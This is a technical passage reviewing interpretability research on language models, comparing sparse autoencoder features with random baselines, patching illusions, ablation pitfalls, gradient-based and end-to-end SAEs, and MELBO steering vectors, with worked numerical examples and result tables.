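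Banuel Dabbah and Boag scaled the directions to length 1, but they don't mention scaling the values along them. SAE directions often have higher variance than isotropic ones, and if they do here, variance could explain some of the gap between 21.9 and 60.7. The post compares how sparse the values are along the two kinds of direction, but not their variance. Higher variance would also increase the effect of ablation, so it might explain some of the correlation between the two measures. A simple check would be to divide each direction's values by their standard deviation and repeat the estimates with covariance-matched directions.

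### Later work on weights and features

Banuel Dabbah and Boag called their experiment exploratory and planned to repeat it with other models, layers and SAEs. By October 2026 they had posted no follow-up on the forum where they published the experiment. Later research has used learning coefficients and related measures but has not repeated their comparison.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the LLC to individual parts of a two-layer transformer, such as single attention heads, and track how the heads specialise during training. They choose which weights to study, whereas the feature-targeted LLC is measured for a chosen direction while all the weights vary. Shirodkar obtains coefficients without random sampling, but for particular ways of changing the weights rather than for directions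 in the residual stream.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) make the closest later comparison with SAEs, using susceptibilities. They sample weights around the trained ones, much as for the LLC. For each token in its context, they measure how the model's loss on that token varies together with a quantity measured on a single attention head. The results for all the heads form the token's susceptibility vector. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar vectors.

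They did this for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and found 510 clusters. The clusters reflect more than token identity. For example, asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks used for italics. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a latent in SAEs trained on the larger Pythia-70M.

This is encouraging for SAEs, because the clusters come from a method that doesn't look for directions in activations. But a match means only that a latent has unusually high values on a cluster's tokens and low values on those of other clusters. The comparison therefore tests whether the two methods group similar texts together, not whether the weights support the latent's direction more than a random one. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, since each token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates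 several latents. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that research on susceptibilities has not addressed whether the measured responses are reproducible.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests another approach on networks whose features are known. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. The kernel's main eigenvectors aligned with the true features in both the toy model of superposition and a small network trained on modular addition. Neither network is a language model, but the feature-targeted LLC has not yet been checked against known features in this way.

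Estimates that take less compute might make such a check easier. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights that keep the KL divergence small. Its method needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD can take many passes through the data. The method also works away from a local minimum. In principle, researchers could apply it to a single direction by using the functional or behavioural loss.

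## When random directions pass and real features fail

Tests of a direction's effects can produce false positives, where a random direction seems to control a concept, and false negatives, where a direction that the model relies on seems to do nothing. Much of the evidence for false positives comes from SAEs, which researchers usually score as whole dictionaries rather than one latent at a time.

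### Known features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, matching the data. They measured recovery as the cosine between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction.

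When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

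TopK's success in the first version shows that the activations contained enough information, so the other designs failed because of something in their training. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder because real features are correlated. But their data may be harder than a language model's in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while an SAE with an L0 of 160 in Gemma-2-2B has one for every 14. Nobody knows how many features are actually active in Gemma, so it's unclear how well the 7–9% applies to language models.

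### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model either, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores instead. If high scores mean that an SAE has found real features, SAEs with random parts should do much worse than ordinary ones. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and larger ones at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

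- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it starts with, while the encoder is free to learn.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent keeps a random encoder vector, which largely determines the texts that activate it. Training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

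They compared the SAEs on explained variance and three other scores. For interpretability, they used detection scoring on 200 latents. GPT-4o-mini described each latent, then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the single latent whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing scores 0.5 here too.

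The causal editing score comes from RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose a model correctly completes one sentence about which country Paris is in and another about which language its people speak. The researcher runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of some latents, chosen by a training procedure, from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the residual stream. The edit succeeds if the model now completes the country sentence with "Japan" but still completes the language sentence with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others.

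The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
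| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the restricted SAEs match trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 for probing comes from the covariance-matched frozen decoder, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one, which did worse on probing.

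Fully random decoders are clearly worse than trained SAEs at causal editing. At the higher L0 values, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, while trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74. Doing nothing already scores about 0.5, and the frozen decoders in the table improve on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAEs do.

The editing test was uninformative at the other two layers. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, and the restricted ones all scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The scores are close because editing facts with any of the SAEs did not work much better than making no edit.

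Across the three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than the restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used three training runs per version, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

### What the restricted SAEs can still learn

Latents can detect concepts even when the decoder is frozen, because the encoder sets their values and is still trained. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on those values, so the frozen decoder's probing score of 0.69 doesn't show that random directions detect concepts nearly as well as learned ones. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two scores, and it did worse on both. Its probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90 on interpretability.

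Even so, latents with random encoder vectors score 0.64, well above guessing. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The probing score of a dictionary's best latent should therefore be compared with that of the best latent in an equally large random dictionary.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a latent to rotate by 37° from its starting direction s. If a feature's direction f is perpendicular to s, the latent can reach

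d = 0.8s + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The typical cosine of a random direction in Gemma-2-2B is 0.021, so this is nearly 30 times as large. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. So no latent is likely to point straight at the feature, but many can point partly towards it.

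The stricter limits are better evidence for the paper's claim. At a limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, but the editing score is still 0.68. Directions only roughly aligned with features are evidently good enough for most of these edits. Decoder directions can also stay close to their starting points in ordinary training. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

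With a fully frozen decoder, latents can't turn towards a feature, so the best available latent is the one that happens to start closest to it. Among 73,728 random directions, the largest cosine with a given feature is usually about 0.09, which is 4.3 times the typical 0.021. Even the best latent is therefore about 85° away from the feature, and less than 1% of its squared length lies along the feature's direction.

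A successful edit must therefore combine many latents. If n latents each have a cosine of c with the target and are otherwise perpendicular to one another, the cosine of their sum with the target is

nc / √(n²c² + n(1 − c²))

The ten closest of the 73,728 random directions have an average cosine of about 0.08 with the target, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.25. The closest 160 average only 0.066, but their sum has a cosine of 0.64, because the parts along the target add up while the rest largely cancel. A large enough random dictionary can therefore approximate a feature well even though none of its directions is close to that feature.

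### A dictionary and its latents

RAVEL tests whether some combination of latents can carry out an edit. That is a reasonable test of a dictionary, but passing it doesn't show that any single latent corresponds to a fact about Paris. To test one latent, a researcher has to choose it in advance, change only that latent, and compare the effect with that of suitable control directions.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that SAEs may learn features as groups of latents rather than single ones. They reply that people label latents and steer with them one at a time, so this defence would undermine the main uses of SAEs. This seems right. They also repeated the probing test with five latents per concept instead of one, and the best restricted SAEs were still only 3 to 8 percentage points behind the trained ones. They present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of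 SAEs in general, and recommend the frozen versions as routine baselines. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper.

Frozen SAEs give a floor for a dictionary's scores. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) propose a ceiling for tasks that researchers already understand. Their example is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They compute a vector for each name by averaging the activations for all the sentences with that answer and subtracting the overall mean. They compute vectors for the repeated name and for the order of the names in the same way.

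These vectors show how well a dictionary could do if it had the right concepts. Some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences were about as effective as the vectors for editing the names and their order. However, the method requires researchers to know the relevant concepts, and choosing different concepts gave no better results.

An SAE can also score well when its latents are unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The reconstructions from SAEs trained on far less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did. RAVEL scores showed no consistent trend with the amount of data. One SAE scored 0.657 with 5 million tokens and 0.641 with 500 million.

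To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder directions. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both methods picked the same partner, and it counted as shared if both cosines were also above 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

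| SAE design | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The proportion of latents that the SAEs shared kept rising after reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Similar functional scores therefore don't mean that two SAEs have found the same features. Counterparts with lower cosine similarity can have quite different meanings. In one pair with a cosine similarity of around 0.5, one latent was active on words about cancer and other medical topics, while the other was active on mathematical expressions and code.

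Even the stricter criterion allows substantial differences. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, projecting one out of an activation that lies along the other removes only 49% (0.7²) of the value. An ablation that worked with one SAE's version of a latent could be much weaker with another's.

The agreement may also come partly from the SAEs' starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights. Some decoder directions barely move early in training, so some latents could match because they started in the same place. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn substantially different features.

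A latent that reappears when an SAE is trained from a different random start is a better candidate for a real feature than one that doesn't. But its reappearance is not evidence that the model uses it, because different SAEs could reliably find the same unused pattern in the activations.

### A patch through an unused route

A single direction can also pass a causal test without taking part in the model's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens with patching. Patching copies the value along a unit vector v from one run into another, much like resample ablation. This changes the output as intended only if the two runs differ along v and the output responds to changes along v. However, one component of v can meet the first condition while an unrelated component meets the second.

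A tiny network shows the problem. It receives a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output is x, and it comes entirely from h₃. Nothing uses h₁, and although the output depends on h₂, h₂ is always zero.

An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0), and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and carries it to the output through h₂, which is normally inactive.

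Such directions are easiest to find among an MLP layer's neurons. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neuron activations to a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, presumably because many later components read the stream and few directions have no effect on any of them.

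Researchers looked for real cases of misleading directions in indirect object identification, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found that editing a fact by a small change to one layer's weights can work through a similar dormant route, which would explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

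Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is to the test that Makelov and colleagues use. The test removes the part of v that has no effect on the next layer and patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, Makelov and colleagues count the direction as illusory.

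In the tiny network, h₃ fails this test. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which leaves 20% of the original effect. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so by this test it would seem more genuine than h₃.

The counterexample's result, however, depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, according to the reply. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 for both directions, although the reply predicts that rescaling would make matters worse. The test can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling, because this network's single output depends on only one direction. An MLP layer's output has hundreds of dimensions, so the example is weak evidence about how well the test works there.

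Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP directions switched the answer to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. But a patch that moves the two names' logits closer together without reversing their order doesn't count as a switch, so patching could have a substantial partial effect and still score low.

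In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, still considers the structure mathematically real but grants that it may not matter if no input can ever activate it. If a feature has to play a part in the model's own computation, a structure that no input activates isn't a feature, however large its effect under patching. Makelov and colleagues also considered whether the MLP layer might contain two real representations whose effects normally cancel out. They found this implausible because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

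Searching for directions makes this kind of error more likely. Potts warns that powerful methods can find directions that match almost any target, even in a network with random weights. He recommends testing them on new kinds of examples. In his group's experiments, structure found in random networks did not generalise meaningfully.

### Activations that no text produces

Every input to the tiny network gives hidden values of the form (x, 0, x), so no input could produce the (3, 2, 1) that resulted from the misleading patch. But patching h₃ from 1 to 5 gives (1, 0, 5), which is also impossible for any input, and that patch correctly identifies the value the network uses. A test can therefore still be valid when it creates an unnatural activation.

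Whether a patch misleads depends on whether it gives a later component a value that the component never normally receives. The misleading patch sets h₂, which the output reads, to 2. The other patch leaves h₁ and h₃ unequal, which has no effect because nothing compares them. In a language model, a researcher could record the normal range of the values that later neurons read, then check whether an intervention pushes them outside it. Grant and colleagues (2026), cited by Potts, found that interventions always move activations away from natural ones, but that this is sometimes harmless.

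Large random pushes can cause the same problem. Suppose many later neurons in Gemma-2-2B compute ReLU(t − 3), where t is normally about 1, so they stay off. A random push of length 200 typically shifts each neuron's t by about 4, up or down. This would turn on about a third of these neurons. The output could then change a lot, even though the push has no particular connection with any of them. A push of length 20 would turn on almost none. An effect that appears only at the larger size is weak evidence about what the model does with ordinary text.

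### Real features that ablation misses

A direction can also fail a test even though the model uses it. One reason is that later components can compensate, which McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect in 2023. As Makelov and colleagues describe it, ablating one component activates others that are normally dormant. For example, when GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, three attention heads usually copy the answer to the output, and researchers have identified eight backup heads for the same job.

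If removing a direction lowers the correct answer's logit by 3 and a backup component responds by raising it by 2, the measured effect is a drop of only 1. To separate these effects, a researcher can hold later components' outputs at their original values during the ablation. This prevents the backup from responding, but it also blocks any effect that normally passes through those components. Researchers can also intervene on all the components that share a role. Makelov and colleagues did this with attention heads in their 2025 evaluation of SAEs because it produced stronger effects than changing single heads.

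Redundant copies cause a similar error without any component changing its behaviour. Suppose that two directions, a and b, both carry a concept with a strength of 1, and that a later layer computes

y = min(1, a + b)

Removing either copy leaves y at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated the directions one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal their effect, but 73,728 latents form about 2.7 billion pairs, so in practice researchers need a reason to suspect particular ones, such as two latents being active on the same texts.

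Removing a latent can also have little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and a latent contributes 3 to the difference between their logits. If the difference is 10, removing the latent reduces it to 7, and the KL divergence is about 0.0007. If the difference is 1.5, removing the latent changes it to −1.5, and the divergence is about 0.95. The latent contributes the same amount in both cases, but the measured effect is about 1,300 times as large in the second.

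Accuracy is even less sensitive, since it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. In Makelov and colleagues' sentences, the average logit difference between the two names is about 3.3, which makes the correct name 27 times as likely as the other. Lowering the difference by 1 would still leave it ten times as likely, so accuracy would not change. This is why they measure the logit difference instead. Choosing prompts on which the model is unsure also helps.

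Ablating a rare feature barely changes the average loss, so researchers have to measure its effect on the tokens where it is active. Enough of these tokens can be hard to find, since a feature active on one token in 300,000 appears only about ten times in a sample of three million. A test also can't detect a feature that isn't among the candidates. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs missed nearly all the rare features, so no test of the latents could have found the missing ones.

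## Finding directions by their effects

Most of the candidate directions so far came from recorded activations, and researchers used effects only to test them. They can also use effects earlier, to select or train directions. If a large effect on the output were enough to make a direction a feature, directions found this way should be easier to interpret than ordinary ones, and repeating the method should find the same ones. Otherwise, the method may just find efficient ways to disturb the model.

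### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

The easiest option is to keep an ordinary SAE and choose its latents differently. To steer a model towards a concept, researchers usually choose a latent that is active on text about that concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes choosing latents by their effect on the output instead.

For each latent, they first apply the logit lens, which treats the decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and lists the 20 tokens it would favour most. The latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's value by ten times the largest latent value on the prompt. They then find the highest-ranked token on the list and calculate

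P = p(1 − r/V)

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

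A latent for the word "primary" at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

The model evidently uses the "primary" direction, since it continues the text as though it had just read the word. The latent's output score is low only because "primary" is unlikely to follow "primary". The California latent that helped Claude 3 Sonnet answer "Sacramento" could also score low for a similar reason. A low output score therefore means that a latent is a poor way to make the model say a word, but is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the latent.

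A high score can mislead too, especially near the end of the model. A random direction also has 20 top tokens, and a large enough push along it at the last layer will raise their logits without further computation. Arad and colleagues compared their selection with random subsets of latents, which doesn't test for this.

The score works well for choosing latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens from each of 50 prompts and counted how many were on the latent's list. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 for all latents to 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9, while discarding latents at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list of 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, is a more independent test because it scores whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows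 the instructions. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B's chat version:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns from examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

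The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the selected latents with AxBench's published scores. The improvement over the unselected latents in the same rerun is smaller, at 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Selection also appears to drop every concept whose latent fails the threshold, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts.

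### Training an SAE to preserve the output

Selection can only choose among latents that an SAE has already learned. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, change what the SAE learns. During training, they replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

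KL + λ · (the sum over i of fᵢ(x))

where KL is the divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. The loss doesn't mention the distance between x and x̂. In the earlier example with two coordinates, an ordinary SAE would work hardest on the high-variance coordinate that nothing reads, while an end-to-end SAE could ignore it.

This freedom has a cost. An end-to-end SAE could produce the right output by a route that the model doesn't normally use, much like the misleading patches through dormant neurons. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a third term:

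β · (the sum over later layers k of ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²)

Here xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation at that layer after the replacement. This penalises reconstructions that produce the right output through unusual intermediate activations.

They trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens and dictionaries of 46,080 latents. At layer 6, they compared three SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

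| SAE | L0 | Latents ever active | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents to preserve the output as well, or almost as well. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably improve it. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity to represent structure that matters little for the output. Braun and colleagues also found a direction of low functional importance that an ordinary SAE represented faithfully and the version with later layers did not.

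The evidence that the latents themselves are better is weaker. Automated interpretability scores, based on about 200 latents per SAE, showed no difference between the ordinary SAE and the version with later layers when L0 was similar. When the increase in loss was similar, the version with later layers scored higher at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10. I give more weight to the comparison at similar L0, because sparser SAEs may have latents that are easier to explain.

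Reproducibility is a more serious problem for the purely end-to-end SAE. Its latents were quite different when Braun and colleagues retrained it from another random start, and its reconstructions led to very different activations in later layers. Many sets of directions can evidently produce nearly the same output. The ordinary SAEs and the version with later layers each found similar latents from different starts. But Paulo and Belrose found substantial differences even between ordinary SAEs, so Braun and colleagues' comparison shows which kinds are more stable without showing that any is stable enough.

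Training an SAE to match later activations makes its latents more reproducible, but it may also bring back some of the original problem of representing structure the model doesn't use. The residual stream carries this structure forward by default, so representing it helps the SAE match later activations. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra loss term may favour less important features.

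End-to-end directions have smaller individual effects than an ordinary SAE's, as noted earlier, but together they can still preserve the output better, because the loss rewards the combined output of all the active latents and doesn't require a large effect from any one of them.

### Penalising attributions

The idea that a feature is both a representation and an action suggests a different loss. In their 2024 proposal for attribution dictionary learning, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic keep the ordinary SAE loss and add two terms that depend on g, the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation:

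‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ + α · Σ |fᵢ(dᵢ · g)| + β · |(x − x̂) · g|

The sums are over all latents. The third term penalises the total size of the latents' attributions, so that few latents affect the prediction on any token. The last term penalises reconstruction errors that would, to a first approximation, change the model's loss. Errors perpendicular to g add nothing to this term. Researchers can save g along with each activation, so they don't have to run the language model again at every training step.

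However, the attribution penalty can't solve the problem of composed features. Suppose that "red" has an attribution of 2 on some token and "square" has an attribution of −1. With separate latents, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. A single "red square" latent that contributes the same vector has an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1, so its penalty is 1. If both attributions have the same sign, the penalties are equal. The combined latent therefore never has a higher penalty, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

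Olah and colleagues briefly tried the loss on a one-layer transformer, and at first glance the features seemed about as good as ordinary SAE features. They did not consider this conclusive. A one-layer transformer is also a poor test of whether the loss helps, because so little computation happens after the SAE.

The penalty also seems hard to train with. One interpretability researcher who used a similar term when trying to decompose a model's weights called it very brittle and sensitive to its settings, but he cautioned that SAEs might not have the same trouble. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, report that putting gradients into an SAE's loss tends to be "unstable and expensive".

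Their alternative, the gradient SAE, uses the gradient only to decide which latents are active. Instead of the k latents with the largest values zᵢ, as in a TopK SAE, it keeps the k latents with the largest

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

and then trains on reconstruction error as usual. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the typical size of dᵢ · g at layer 7 of GPT-2 small was only 0.00002 to 0.00003. A latent with a value of 2 and a typical sensitivity of 0.000025 therefore scores 7, and beats a latent with a value of 5 that has no effect on the loss.

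With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The gradient SAE's reconstructions also preserved the model's predictions slightly better. The two SAEs differed more in steering. On average, pushing along a gradient SAE latent raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards over five times as much as a push of the same length along a TopK latent, and it raised other tokens' probabilities less. The strongest latents in both SAEs had about equally large effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect. Three human raters, who did not know which SAE each latent came from, found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

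So these latents are more effective and more targeted, with no apparent loss of interpretability. It is less clear whether they represent a larger number of distinct features. The gradient SAE's directions were more tightly clustered than TopK's, and the model's loss was most sensitive to the directions in the tightest clusters. The gradient SAE may be assigning several similar latents to one sensitive region.

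The gradient also depends on which token actually comes next in the text, so the choice of active latents can contain information that the activation does not. This could make the reconstructions look better than they should. Another limitation, mentioned by Olmo and colleagues, is that a gradient may be close to zero on an activation plateau even if a longer push in the same direction would have a large effect.

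The more recent *Gradient Atoms* (2026) uses gradients instead of activations. It computes a gradient for each training document with respect to the model's weights, rescales it to length 1, and learns a sparse dictionary of these gradients. Each entry, or atom, is a direction in which several documents would change the weights. The paper scores an atom by the average cosine between the full gradients of its top documents. A high score means the documents would change the model in similar ways, but this could be merely because they share vocabulary. The atoms are also directions in weight space, so they don't directly show which directions in the residual stream the model uses.

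### Searching for the largest change

All of these SAE methods still depend on how activations are distributed in a large body of text. MELBO can start from a single prompt. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjust it to change a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the method maximises

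the sum over tokens t of ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where hₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation on token t and R is a fixed length. Using a higher power than 2 concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The search ends at different local maxima from different starting points, and Mack and Turner can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the previous ones.

Mack and Turner found that, for most of the prompts they tried, the vectors produced varied but fluent text at some intermediate length, even though the objective doesn't reward meaningful changes and might have led to gibberish or no visible effect. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made a small Qwen model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. This improvement is much better evidence that the vector is meaningful than a large change in activations,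 because the objective included neither accuracy nor the other problems.

Such vectors are a minority. In one run with a larger Qwen model, most of the 32 vectors only made the model reword its usual answer. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained 128 vectors and judged several to correspond to real features. Someone therefore has to read MELBO's results and decide which vectors are interesting, and that person may see meaning in chance variation.

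Mack and Turner argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, since later layers evidently use it. They also observed that random vectors of the same length usually did little. But in any network that is more sensitive in some directions than in others, a search for the largest effect will find a vector with a larger effect than random ones, whether or not the network has features. The direction with the largest effect may also lie between two features, as in the earlier example of two neurons that read along vectors 60° apart. In their work on the exponent p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise note that interpretable steering alone doesn't establish that a direction is a feature of the model. Their own search for high exponents had a similar problem.

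It is also unclear how often the vectors reveal something the model would do without them. A commenter on the MELBO post wanted measurements of how far the method elicits natural behaviours that already exist in the model. A vector could lead to fluent, coherent output even if no text produces anything close to it.

### Hundreds of directions with the same effect

A follow-up experiment shows that an effect can fail to identify a single direction. In 2024, the forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started with a MELBO vector of length 7 that made a small Qwen chat model answer in Python. It then trained new vectors to produce the same average activation at layer 16, each perpendicular to the original and to all the others. More than 800 of them also made the model write code. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities were very close to those with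 the original vector.

The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, and when the author shortened some of them to length 7, they no longer had any visible effect. So other directions can produce the same effect, but the original needs an unusually short push to do it.

All of these vectors may act through a single direction that later layers use. Suppose the model writes code when the value along a unit vector r reaches 3.5, and the original vector has a cosine of 0.5 with r. A push of length 7 along the original vector is then enough. The remaining three quarters of r's squared length lies in dimensions perpendicular to the original. If it is spread evenly over 800 perpendicular directions, each has a cosine of about 0.031 with r. A push of length 7 along any of them would bring the value along r to only 0.2, but a push of length 114 would bring it to 3.5.

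However, the average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, and the average of the first two did so only some of the time. This contradicts the explanation, because if each vector shifts the value along r by 3.5, their average does too and should also produce code. The vectors therefore seem to produce similar results in different, non-linear ways.

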